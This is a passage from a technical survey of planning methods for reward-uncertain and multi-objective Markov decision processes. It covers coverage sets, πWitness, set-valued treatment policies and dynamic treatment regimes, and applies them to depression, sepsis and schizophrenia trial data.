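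Roijers and colleagues prove that deterministic policies that depend only on the current state are enough to build a coverage set, because fixing the weights leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy of this kind. The coverage set is also enough for non-linear preferences if the agent may pick one of its policies at random at the start and then stick to it. Such mixtures can match or Pareto-dominate the expected scores of any other policy. A planner needs the larger Pareto set only when preferences may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic, the two conditions under which a3 was worth keeping. The result applies to preferences over average totals, so it doesn't cover the case of the patient who cares about her own single outcome.

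Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010) calls a policy "nondominated" if it is optimal for some feasible reward function. Roijers and colleagues use "undominated" in the same way. Both terms mean potentially optimal, which is confusing because a3 would count as dominated even though no single treatment dominates it.

### Finding every potentially optimal policy

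Planning researchers had already studied a problem with the same structure in *partially observable* MDPs, where the agent cannot see the full state and has to act on probabilities. Roijers and colleagues describe how White and Kim (1980) converted one problem into the other by supposing that only one of the objectives is real and the agent doesn't know which. The agent's probabilities for the objectives then play the role of the weights. In both problems, each policy's value is linear in the weights or probabilities, and the best available value for any given weights or probabilities is the maximum of these linear functions.

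*Convex hull value iteration* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) works backwards from later states to earlier ones. It stores a set of value vectors for each state and action, where ordinary value iteration stores one number. To update a set, the algorithm pools the vectors of all actions available in each possible next state, combines them according to the probabilities of those states, and keeps only the vectors that are best under at least one weight.

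Regan and Boutilier adapted a method called Witness from partially observable problems. They describe a policy by its *occupancy frequencies*, the total discounted time it spends on each state–action pair. These frequencies serve as the value vector, and the unknown rewards as the weights. Their algorithm, πWitness, runs as follows:

1. Choose any feasible reward function, solve the MDP for it, and put the optimal policy on a list.
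2. Take a policy from the list and consider a small change to it: take a different action in one state, then follow the original policy.
3. Use a linear program to search for a feasible reward function, the "witness", under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far.
4. If there is a witness, solve the MDP for that reward function, add the optimal policy to the list, and search again with the same change.
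5. When no small change to any listed policy has a witness, stop.

The algorithm cannot stop before its list of policies is complete. If the list is incomplete, some reward function has no optimal policy on it. The best listed policy for that reward function can then be improved by some small change, and the changed policy is better under that reward function than every listed policy.

The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, constraints and policies found, but the number of policies can be enormous. Regan and Boutilier tested random MDPs with 64 states and varied the number of unknown reward parameters. The table gives averages over 20 problems of each kind.

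| Unknown reward parameters | Policies found | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered far less. When rewards depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11 and the running time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. Results varied widely between problems, with standard deviations often close to the averages.

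πWitness slows down as its list grows because each linear program compares the changed policy with every policy on the list. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid these comparisons. Each policy is optimal throughout some flat-sided region of the space of reward functions, and together the regions fill that space like tiles. Their algorithm moves from tile to tile:

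1. Solve the MDP for any feasible reward function.
2. Write down the boundaries of the region where the resulting policy stays optimal. There is at most one boundary per state–action pair.
3. For each boundary, use a linear program to find a feasible reward function slightly beyond it.
4. Solve the MDP there. If the policy is new, add it to the list and explore its region in turn.
5. Stop when no unexplored regions remain.

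These linear programs don't grow with the list, so the running time is proportional to the number of policies. In Oh and Kim's tests on random problems, the method was typically orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. The step across each boundary has to be small, since a larger one could skip a thin region and miss its policy. Oh and Kim's target set includes a policy only if it is strictly better than the others for some reward function, whereas Regan and Boutilier accept ties.

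A faster search doesn't shrink the set of potentially optimal policies. Oh and Kim's problems with 64 states and four reward dimensions had about 10,700 such policies on average, while Regan and Boutilier found about 10 in problems of the same nominal size, probably because the two teams generated rewards differently. The number of reward dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how many potentially optimal policies to expect.

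### Stopping with part of the set

A planner can stop before the list is complete and accept a small loss. The loss at a given reward function is the best value any policy could achieve minus the best value achieved by a policy on the list. The planner judges the partial list by its largest loss over all feasible reward functions.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier give an algorithm that bounds this loss. It divides the feasible reward functions into regions according to which listed policy is best. The loss is convex within each region, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm solves the MDP at every corner, adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest loss to the list, and repeats until the loss at every corner is within the chosen tolerance. On random problems with 128 states, the largest loss fell below 1% of its starting value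 after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage narrowed when the number of reward parameters increased from six to eight.

Oh and Kim's method is quicker but has no such bound. It draws random straight lines through the space of reward functions and collects the policy of each region that a line crosses. They compared it with a version of πWitness that stops early, measuring the error that each partial list caused in minimax regret, a worst-case measure of lost value. On the problems with 10,700 policies, their method brought the error below 5% in 26 seconds with 730 policies. πWitness took 243 seconds but needed only 72 policies. The shorter list may be worth the extra time if a program has to search it after every user answer.

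The list can also change as the user answers questions. Regan and Boutilier store the reward function that first showed each policy to be optimal. If that reward function is still feasible after an answer, the policy stays. Otherwise, they rerun the linear program for a finite list and drop the policy if its best margin is negative. They tested this on a model with 12 unknown reward parameters, which represents a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as hand-washing. They limited the starting list to fewer than 5% of the potentially optimal policies so that each regret calculation took at most a second. While the caregiver considered each question, the program had ten seconds to remove policies that could no longer be optimal and add new ones. It found the optimal policy after about 60 questions with these updates, but never found it when the list was fixed.

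## Sets of nearly equivalent actions in sequential problems

The methods so far need a number for everything that matters to the user. Hospital records may show whether a patient survived but not how much she minded the side effects. An adviser can model the one reward it has data on and offer every action that does nearly as well as the best one on that reward. The clinician and patient then choose among those actions based on what the model leaves out. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, expect this approach to suit rewards such as survival, because different doses of a drug may give a patient the same chance of survival but different side effects.

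### The worst-case value of a set-valued policy

A *set-valued policy* Π assigns each state s a non-empty set Π(s) of allowed actions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) introduced the idea in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* and called it a non-deterministic policy. Unlike a random policy, a set-valued policy attaches no probabilities to the allowed actions, so its expected reward depends on how the user chooses among them.

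Milani Fard and Pineau assume that the user always picks the worst allowed action. The *worst-case value* of state s is then

V^Π(s) = min over a in Π(s) of Q^Π(s, a), where

Q^Π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V^Π(s′)].

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the next state. To compute these values, a planner can delete the forbidden actions, negate every reward and solve the resulting MDP as usual.

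The assumption may be reasonable even though patients and clinicians aren't trying to lose reward, because reasons outside the model can push all of a patient's choices in the same direction. For example, if weaker drugs have fewer side effects, a patient who hates side effects may choose the weakest allowed drug every time.

Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. A set-valued policy is near-optimal within tolerance ε if

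V^Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s) for every state s.

This definition requires V* to be non-negative. Adding an action cannot raise the worst-case value, so a planner who maximized only that value would never need more than one action per state. The planner therefore fixes a tolerance ε and looks for large sets whose worst-case value stays within it.

Tang and colleagues prefer this relative tolerance to a fixed margin. A fixed loss of 5 percentage points would be modest for a patient with a 95% chance of survival, but it would halve the chances of a patient who started at 10%. However, the effect of a relative tolerance depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a 5% tolerance allows a 99% chance of survival to fall to about 94%, which means six times as many deaths. If death counts as −1, the same tolerance allows a fall only to about 96.5%.

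### Small losses add up

The simplest way to build the sets is to compare each action's value with the optimal value. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s. The rule allows a in s whenever Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s).

Under this rule, the total can fall below the tolerance in two steps. Suppose the best action earns 1 at each step, with no discounting, so the best total is 2 and a 5% tolerance requires at least 1.9. Another action earns 0.9 at the first step, and another earns 0.95 at the second. The 0.9 action passes because an optimal second step would bring the total to 1.9. The 0.95 action passes because it earns 95% of the 1 still available. But a user who takes both earns only 1.85.

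The test for each action assumes that all later choices will be optimal. Tang and colleagues prove that if every allowed action has a Q* within d of the optimum, the total worst-case loss is at most d/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 100d. An analyst can therefore keep the total loss within an acceptable limit by setting d to a hundredth of that limit, but this may leave few actions to choose from.

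If the user can return to earlier states, the simple rule can fail much more badly. She loses little value by taking one step away from the goal if she then heads straight for it, but she may step away every time she gets close. Tang and colleagues tested the rule on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle where an agent must reach a goal without falling into the water. The loss exceeded the tolerance at settings below 4%, and at a higher setting the rule's worst-case value was less than 10% of the optimum.

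### Policies that cannot be enlarged

Milani Fard and Pineau's *conservative* policy avoids this problem by assuming that later choices will use up the whole tolerance. It allows action a in state s if

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε)E[V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s).

The test depends only on the optimal values, so whether an action passes doesn't depend on which other actions the policy allows. There is therefore exactly one conservative policy. In the two-step task, the 0.9 action fails because 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85, while the 0.95 action passes.

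Rearranging the inequality shows that the loss V*(s) − Q*(s, a) can be at most ε/(1 − ε) times the action's immediate reward, or about 5.3% of it when ε is 5%. An action with no immediate reward is therefore allowed only if it is exactly optimal. If all the reward comes at the end of a task, the conservative policy allows only optimal actions before then. This probably explains why Tang and colleagues found that it offered no alternatives on FrozenLake, where most of the reward comes from reaching the goal.

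A planner can allow more actions by looking for policies that meet the tolerance but would break it if they allowed any further action. The two-step task has two such policies, one that adds the 0.95 action to the best actions and one that adds the 0.9 action. Each meets the tolerance, but their union breaks it by allowing the total of 1.85, so whether an action is acceptable depends on what the policy allows elsewhere.

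The second policy here leaves out the 0.95 action, which the conservative policy allows. It is therefore a counterexample to Milani Fard and Pineau's statement that every policy of this kind includes the conservative one.

### Finding the largest policy

Milani Fard and Pineau give two algorithms for finding the valid policy with the most allowed actions. The first is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable x(s, a) is 1 if the policy allows action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't, and V(s) represents the worst-case value. The program maximizes the number of allowed actions, using the values V(s) only to break ties, subject to

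V(s) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s) for every state,

Σₐ x(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state, and

V(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + M(1 − x(s, a)) for every state and action.

The third constraint prevents V(s) from exceeding the worst-case value of any allowed action. The number M is large enough that the constraint has no effect for forbidden actions.

The second algorithm is a tree search:

1. Start with the conservative policy.
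2. Add an action if the enlarged policy still meets the tolerance in every state.
3. Keep adding actions in the same way, then go back and try other combinations.
4. Return the largest policy found.

If adding an action breaks the tolerance, the search can skip every policy that contains the resulting one, because adding more actions can't bring it back within the tolerance. Both algorithms can take time exponential in the number of state–action pairs. On random problems, the search time grew more slowly than the program's as the number of pairs increased; raising the tolerance increased the search time but left the program's roughly constant.

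The search can miss the largest valid policy if it starts from the conservative policy. Suppose the first step of the two-step task also offers an action that earns 0.92. The largest valid policy then allows four actions: all three at the first step and only the best at the second. The search starts with the second-step 0.95 action already allowed, so it can't add the 0.9 or 0.92 action and returns a policy with three actions, while the mixed-integer program finds the policy with four.

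Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that finding the largest policy was NP-complete, which would make a fast general algorithm unlikely, but they had no proof. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, proved that a closely related problem is NP-hard. In their problem, each forbidden action carries a penalty, and the goal is to keep the expected reward above a bound with the lowest total penalty. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, with item weights as penalties. The proof doesn't directly settle the original question, because Milani Fard and Pineau count all actions equally and require near-optimality in every state, while Dräger and colleagues require the bound only from the starting state.

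Penalties have a practical advantage over counting actions. Five doses of one drug count as five actions but may give a patient less choice than one dose each of two drugs. The analyst can set a larger penalty for forbidding the only alternative drug than for forbidding one more dose. Dräger and colleagues also use solvers that find successively better solutions, so an analyst who runs out of time still has a valid policy.

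### Treatments for depression

Milani Fard and Pineau ran the tree search on data from a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression, who could have up to four rounds of treatment. A patient's state was the round and her symptom score, divided into four bands. With 19 treatments, this made 304 state–action pairs, too many for the mixed-integer program. The reward was 1 for remission and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value was the probability of remission. The table shows how many treatments the policy allowed in the second round.

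| Tolerance | Score 5–9 | Score 9–12 | Score 12–16 | Score 16–27 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 seconds |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 seconds |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12.3 seconds |
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 118.7 seconds |

For patients with the mildest symptoms, a tolerance of zero left only cognitive therapy. A tolerance of 2% added sertraline, bupropion, and a combination of citalopram and buspirone. Therapy and medication differ in cost, side effects and the time they take, so the choice between them matters. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that a doctor could consult the whole table, using small tolerances when she wants to rely more on the model and larger ones when she trusts her own assessment.

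The model's estimates are probably too rough for such fine distinctions. If the best plan gives a 50% chance of remission, a 2% tolerance allows that chance to fall to 49%. Even if 4,000 patients had all completed four rounds, there would be only about 53 observations per state–action pair, far too few to detect a difference of one percentage point. The search nevertheless treats the estimated probabilities as exact. Milani Fard and Pineau tested hints of this kind on people playing a web-navigation game, but they didn't try these sets with doctors.

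Marrero, Lavieri and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, use simulation to find sets of actions whose results are not statistically different from the optimum. An action can belong to such a set because it is nearly as good as the optimal action or because the estimates are too noisy to show that it is worse, and a clinician would want to know which reason applies.

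### The near-greedy rule

Tang and colleagues wanted a method that could learn from experience without a model of the transition probabilities. Their *near-greedy* rule is

Π(s) = {a : Q^Π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s)}.

The near-greedy rule replaces the conservative policy's assumption about future losses with the worst-case value of the sets actually offered. For example, suppose the first step of the two-step task offers rewards of 1 or 0.94, and the second offers 1 or 0.97. The near-greedy rule allows the 0.94 action because the worst total is 0.94 + 0.97 = 1.91. The conservative policy rejects it because it assumes a second reward of 0.95, which gives a total of 1.89.

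The rule is circular, since the sets depend on Q^Π and Q^Π depends on the sets. If the process can never return to an earlier state and rewards are non-negative, exactly one policy satisfies the rule. A planner can find this policy by working backwards from the final states. When it reaches a state, it has already computed the worst-case value of everything that follows, so it can check each action against the rule. No set is empty, because the optimal action always passes. Its immediate reward is unchanged, and the worst-case value of each later state is at least 1 − ε times the optimal value.

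The near-greedy rule works backwards, so later steps can use up the tolerance first, and the resulting policy may not allow as many actions as possible. Tang and colleagues compared the rule with the mixed-integer program on a chain of states with four actions each. At a 3% tolerance, the near-greedy policy allowed an average of 2 actions per state and the program's policy allowed 2.25. At 4%, the averages were 2.25 and 2.5. The two methods allowed equal numbers at the other tolerances tested.

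With cycles, there may be no solution. In one example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the tolerance is 20%. Moving right from state 1 leads to state 2, and moving right from state 2 ends the task with a reward of 1. Moving left from state 2 leads back to state 1 and earns nothing. If the policy forbids moving left, that move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the required 0.8, so the rule requires allowing it. But if the policy allows it, the user might go back and forth forever and earn nothing, so the rule requires forbidding it.

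A near-optimal set-valued policy can exist even when the near-greedy method doesn't converge. On a chain that allowed backward moves, the method failed to converge at a 20% tolerance, but the mixed-integer program found a valid policy with two actions per state. At tolerances up to 10%, both methods found policies of the same size. Tang and colleagues suggest adding information such as the visit number to each state, which can remove the cycles but creates more states.

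The learning algorithm keeps an estimate of Q^Π for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it does the following:

1. List the actions in s′ whose current estimates are at least (1 − ε)V*(s′).
2. If the list contains any actions, set the target to r plus γ times the lowest estimate on the list. If it is empty, use the highest estimate of any action in s′.
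3. Move the estimate for (s, a) part of the way towards the target.

The algorithm needs V*, which a program can estimate with Q-learning, a standard method for learning optimal values from experience. Tang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the unique solution when there are no cycles and rewards are non-negative, under the usual conditions on step sizes and on how often the program tries each action.

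### Treatments for sepsis

Tang and colleagues applied the algorithm to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Every four hours, the model chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They grouped patients into 750 health states and considered only treatments that doctors had used at least five times in that state (or the most common one if none met that threshold). The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. The convergence proof doesn't apply to this problem because patients can return to an earlier state and some rewards are negative.

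With a 5% tolerance, half the states had more than one allowed treatment. Tang and colleagues used two statistical methods to estimate how policies would have performed on patients held out from training.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One treatment per state | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with 5% tolerance | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The actual patients' average return was 73.1. Tang and colleagues put the loss from offering sets at about 5–8%, but the figures in the table give 8.0% and 2.7%. If we ignore discounting, a return of 91.6 corresponds to 95.8% survival and 84.3 to about 92.2%. Offering sets therefore nearly doubles the death rate by the first estimate, from 4.2% to 7.9%, and raises it from 3.9% to about 5.2% by the second.

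These numbers don't test the worst-case guarantee, which concerns a clinician who always picks the worst allowed treatment. The evaluation represents a clinician who mixes treatments, with 99% of the probability spread over the allowed ones and 1% over the others. Tang and colleagues also warn that current methods for evaluating a policy from other people's decisions are limited. Their main aim was to see whether the sets looked reasonable.

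Many did. For example, the algorithm often grouped similar amounts of fluid together. But it also treated very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that the outcome is similar either way. Alternatively, the 750 states may not fully capture how ill patients are. Doctors give the highest doses mainly to the sickest patients, so those doses would then look less effective than they are.

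Healthier patients had larger sets on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The relative tolerance also contributes, because it allows a loss of 4.5 in a state worth 90 but only 1 in a state worth 20.

### Other assumptions about the user

In the original two-step task, the simple rule's sets give a total of 1.85 if the user always picks the worst action, 1.925 on average if she picks at random, and 2 if she always picks the best. They miss the target of 1.9 only in the first case. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) assigns values to sets of treatments using a choice function, a model of how the clinician picks from the set.

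*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), which studies sequences of recommendations, values the sets optimistically, by the best policy that uses only the offered actions. Adding a terrible action doesn't lower this value, so the method also minimizes the expected size of the sets. Offering more actions can change the best policy and therefore which states the user reaches, so the threshold that keeps the fewest actions in each state doesn't always give the smallest sets on average.

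A designer can also measure how people choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they put out burning tiles to contain a wildfire. A trained AI agent scored the available tiles, and the program rescaled the scores in each state from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Players could choose any tile scoring within ε of the best. The program also gave the lower-ranked tiles a small random boost, so that average performance changed smoothly with ε and the best ε was easier to find.

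With ε around 0.1, players earned 29.65% more reward than unaided players and 2.31% more than the AI agent alone. This is evidence that something close to the simple rule can work well for people. But Straitouri and colleagues tested only one simple game, and a good average doesn't limit the loss from an unlucky series of choices. They also rescale the tiles' scores to run from 0 to 1, so ε isn't a fixed share of the reward. When all the tiles are almost equally good, rescaling spreads their scores apart, and a small ε can still forbid most of them.

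### Considerations outside the model

If the model is accurate and the user stays within the sets, the worst-case guarantee limits the loss in the modelled reward, but not in anything the model leaves out. For example, suppose the adviser models only the efficacy of the five treatments (the second feature) and sets a tolerance of 10%. The best score is 9, for a1, so a treatment needs at least 8.1 to be included. Only a1 = (1, 9) and a5 = (0.5, 8.5) qualify. The set therefore includes a5, which is worse than a1 on both features, and excludes the gentle a2 and the moderate a3.

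If the patient's weight on freedom from side effects is 0.7, a2 is worth 6.6 to her, a1 is worth 3.4 and a5 is worth 2.9. The set meets its guarantee but leaves out her best option. Increasing the tolerance is a poor remedy, since it would have to be about 46% to include a3 and 89% to include a2.

A tolerance-based set therefore works best when the omitted considerations could justify only a small loss in the modelled reward, as when two equally effective drugs differ in price. If an omitted consideration could justify a large loss, as side effects could for this patient, the analyst should measure it and add it as a second reward feature.

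## Sequences of choices when the weights may change

Adding side effects as a second feature makes it harder to plan treatment that takes several steps. To judge today's drug, a planner has to know which drug will follow it, and that depends on how the patient will weigh symptoms against side effects by then. Statisticians call a multi-step treatment plan a *dynamic treatment regime*. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines it as a sequence of treatment rules tailored to a person's changing condition. Standard methods optimize one outcome. Experts could combine several outcomes into a single score, but according to *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024), it is nearly impossible to predict how the choice of score will affect the recommended treatments.

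Suppose a patient chooses twice, each time from X = (10, 0), Y = (0, 10) and Z = (6, 6), and the two results are added together. As before, w is the weight on the first feature. X is the best option when w is above 0.6, Y when w is below 0.4, and Z in between. The table shows the totals.

| First choice | Then X | Then Y | Then Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (20, 0) | (10, 10) | (16, 6) |
| Y | (10, 10) | (0, 20) | (6, 16) |
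| Z | (16, 6) | (6, 16) | (12, 12) |

Choosing X and then Y gives (10, 10), while choosing Z twice gives (12, 12). Each choice in the first sequence is best under some weight, but the sequence is worse than choosing Z twice under every weight.

### One weight vector for the whole sequence

This can't happen if the patient uses the same weights at both steps. At w = 0.7 she chooses X twice, and at w = 0.5 she chooses Z twice. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, compute the best plan for every fixed weight vector at once. They build on *fitted-Q iteration*, which works backwards from the last decision and uses regression on past patients' records to estimate the value of each action. With two features, their method runs as follows:

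1. For the last decision, fit one regression per feature to predict the result from the patient's condition and treatment. The prediction for any w is the weighted average of the two predictions.
2. For each patient in the data, find the best treatment at every w and record the weights at which it changes.
3. Pool these switching weights across patients. Between two neighbouring ones, every patient's best value is a straight line in w.
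4. For the previous decision, run the regression at each pooled weight, using the immediate reward plus the best later value as the target. Fill in the weights between by interpolation.
5. Find the new switching weights and repeat for earlier decisions.

The result is exact for every w, given the regression model. Pooling also saves work when the next state is uncertain. Suppose a treatment leads either to a state that offers X, Y and Z or to one that offers a1 and a2. The best option changes at 0.4 and 0.6 in the first state and at 0.5 in the second, so the planner needs to track only three switching weights. Barrett and Narayanan's earlier method would combine every vector from one state with every vector from the other, producing six vectors.

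The worst-case number of switching weights still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With 1,000 patients and four treatments, the last decision can produce about 3,000 of them. With three features, the switching weights become lines that divide a triangle of weight vectors into pieces. The worst-case number of pieces grows at the same rate as with two features, but Lizotte and colleagues give no practical algorithm for four or more features.

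They call their approach "inverse preference elicitation". The program shows the range of weights for which each treatment is best, instead of asking the patient for her weights. A patient with only a rough idea of her priorities can then see whether it is enough to settle the choice. The method can also find treatments that aren't best for any patient at any weight, which a hospital might leave off its standard list.

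### Keeping many possible futures

Lizotte and Laber let the weights change between decisions and also allow non-linear preferences. Their *non-deterministic fitted-Q* algorithm has no single future plan to assume, so it stores the results of many:

1. For the last decision, predict each feature separately. In each state, allow every treatment that no other treatment beats on all features.
2. List the rules that a patient might follow at that decision. Each rule picks one allowed treatment in each recorded state.
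3. For the previous decision, run the regressions once for each listed rule. Each treatment now has several value vectors, one for each way the patient might choose later.
4. Compare these vectors to decide which treatments to allow.
5. Move back another decision and repeat, combining each new rule with each stored sequence of later rules.

The list in step 2 could be impractically long. If 100 recorded patients each have two allowed treatments, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign them. Lizotte and Laber therefore keep only rules that choose the treatment with the highest score, where each score is a weighted sum of fixed state and treatment variables.

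To see why this helps, suppose the only state variable is a symptom score and the rule gives one drug above a cutoff and the other below it. Moving the cutoff changes the rule only when it passes a patient, so 100 patients with different scores allow only 200 assignments. With more variables, the cutoff becomes a flat boundary, but the same idea applies. For n patients, |A| treatments and p coefficients in the scoring formula, the number of rules is at most of the order of

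nᵖ · |A|²ᵖ.

This is polynomial in n when p and |A| are fixed, but exponential in p. The number of stored sequences can also grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In the schizophrenia data described below, this restriction cut one list from more than 10¹²⁴ rules to 1,213 and another from 1,048,576 to 98.

It mostly removes rules that nobody would follow, such as switching back and forth between two drugs as symptoms get steadily worse. But a patient whose priorities change with her condition might follow a rule that no linear score can reproduce.

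Step 4 needs a way to compare treatments that each have several value vectors. Lizotte and Laber offer two. The *lenient* test allows a treatment if, for at least one later rule, no other first treatment can dominate it with any later rule. The *strict* test requires this for every later rule. (The names are not theirs.)

In the example, the lenient test allows X, Y and Z at the first step. It allows X because choosing X twice gives (20, 0), which nothing dominates. But the patient may choose Y after X and end up with (10, 10), which is dominated. The strict test rejects X because of that possibility and rejects Y for the same reason. It allows only Z, because every sequence that starts with Z is undominated. A patient who cares only about the first feature then gets at most 16, from Z and X, although choosing X twice would have given her 20.

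The strict test can also reject every treatment, so Lizotte and Laber use the lenient one in their main algorithm. They call treatments that pass the strict test extremely safe, provided the patient keeps to the allowed treatments later. That is true in the example but not in general, because the test compares a treatment only with *other* first treatments. Suppose the only reasonable first treatment leads to one of two equally likely states, and both offer X, Y and Z. A patient who chooses X in one state and Y in the other can expect (5, 5), but choosing Z in both would give (6, 6).

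### Differences too small to matter

Pareto dominance removes a treatment that is slightly worse on one feature and equal on the rest, even if no doctor would care about the difference. It also keeps a treatment that is slightly better on one feature and far worse on another. *Practical domination* tries to fix both problems. For each feature d, a clinician names a threshold Δ_d, and smaller differences don't count. Option a practically dominates option b if

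- b is better than a by at most Δ_d on every feature d, and
- b is worse than a by more than Δ_d on at least one feature.

With thresholds of 0.5, a3 = (4.9, 4.9) no longer removes a4 = (4.6, 4.6), so a doctor could still prescribe a4 to someone allergic to a3.

Practical dominance is not transitive, and so not a partial order, because small differences add up. Lizotte and Laber give the example of b1 = (4.9, 4.9), b2 = (3, 5.2) and b3 = (1.8, 5.6), again with thresholds of 0.5. Option b1 practically dominates b2, which is only 0.3 better on the second feature and 1.9 worse on the first. Option b2 practically dominates b3 in the same way. But b1 doesn't practically dominate b3, because b3 is 0.7 better on the second feature. If the list contains only b1 and b3, both stay. Adding b2 removes b3, and b2 is removed as well, so the patient has less choice from a longer list of treatments.

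With three features, practical dominance can form a cycle. The options (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), with thresholds of 1, are an example. The second option practically dominates the first, since it gains 2 on one feature and loses only 1 on each of the others. In the same way, the third practically dominates the second, and the first practically dominates the third. A screen that removed every practically dominated option would therefore leave none.

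To repair this, Lizotte and Laber define *strong practical domination*, in which option a dominates b only if a is at least as good on every feature and better by more than Δ_d on at least one. This relation is transitive, and screening with it keeps b1, b2 and b3. But it also keeps treatments that accept a large loss on one feature for a trivial gain on another. The program therefore attaches a warning to any treatment that survives the strong test but would fail the original one. Warnings don't affect the calculations for earlier decisions.

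### The schizophrenia trial

Both teams tested their methods on data from the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE), an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five randomly assigned drugs: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Those who stopped because the drug didn't control their symptoms entered an "efficacy" group, where half received clozapine, a powerful drug with serious side effects. Those who stopped because of side effects entered a "tolerability" group.

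The two main features were symptoms and body mass index at the end of a patient's time in the study. The researchers converted each to a percentile and reversed it so that higher was better.

When Lizotte and colleagues held the weights fixed, olanzapine was the best first drug for patients who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone for those who cared only about body weight. Quetiapine and perphenazine were never the best first choice for anyone. When they added quality of life as a third feature, every drug became the best first choice for some combination of patient and weights, so a hospital that had dropped quetiapine and perphenazine after the first analysis would have done so too soon.

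They also multiplied the body-weight score by 50 to see what a badly chosen unit would do. In the tolerability group, the same three drugs were each best at some weight, in the same order, but the ranges for two of them became very narrow and lay near one end of the scale. A program that tried only a grid of weights could have missed risperidone.

Lizotte and Laber applied their method to 1,460 patients and compared how many of the five first drugs each rule allowed.

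| Rule for the first drug | Average number of drugs allowed | States where the rule removed a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed linear weights | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance, lenient test | 4.14 | 68% |
| Strong practical domination, lenient test, drugs with warnings removed | 4.30 | 55% |
| Strong practical domination, strict test | 2.56 | 100% |

The thresholds for practical domination were 2.5 percentile points. Lizotte and Laber argue that the better of two acceptable rules is the one that allows more choice. But a list averaging 4.3 of the five drugs hardly narrows the decision, and they did not test whether clinicians or patients chose better with it. They also do not report how many of the allowed sequences were dominated, as X followed by Y is.

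Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012; published in *Biometrics* in 2014) had already tried a simpler version in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, with two treatments at each of two decisions. For each of two outcomes, a clinician states the smallest improvement that would justify changing treatment, all else equal. The program recommends a single treatment if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by as much on the other. Otherwise it offers both. For the first decision, the program repeats this test for each rule the clinician might follow at the second, and offers every treatment that it would offer under at least one of those rules.

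With thresholds of 5 percentile points, the CATIE results were:

| Decision | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second drug, tolerability group | 295 | Olanzapine or another drug | Both offered to everyone |
| Second drug, efficacy group | 56 | Clozapine or another drug | Only clozapine for most patients; both for roughly the leanest quarter |
| First drug | 974 | Perphenazine or one of the four newer drugs | Both offered to the example patient, after checking 61,659 later rules |

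In the tolerability group, the model estimated that olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on body weight for a typical patient. If the estimates are right, the two outcomes conflict, but the standard error on the symptom difference is about 3.4 points, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 13 points.

The result for the efficacy group is less certain. Only the leanest patients got a choice because the model estimated that clozapine affects their weight more. That estimate is barely larger than its standard error, so we can't conclude from the data that starting weight makes any difference. Laber and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and treated the estimates as exact when comparing the two. Lizotte and Laber leave accounting for this uncertainty to future work.

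Laber and colleagues' method avoids asking for trade-offs between outcomes, as they say, but its thresholds still imply some. A gain of 5 points on symptoms outweighs a loss of 4.9 on body weight, but even a gain of 50 points is not enough to decide between treatments when the loss is 5. In the efficacy group, clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms, yet a predicted loss of just over 5 points on body weight was enough to return the other drugs to the set of acceptable choices.

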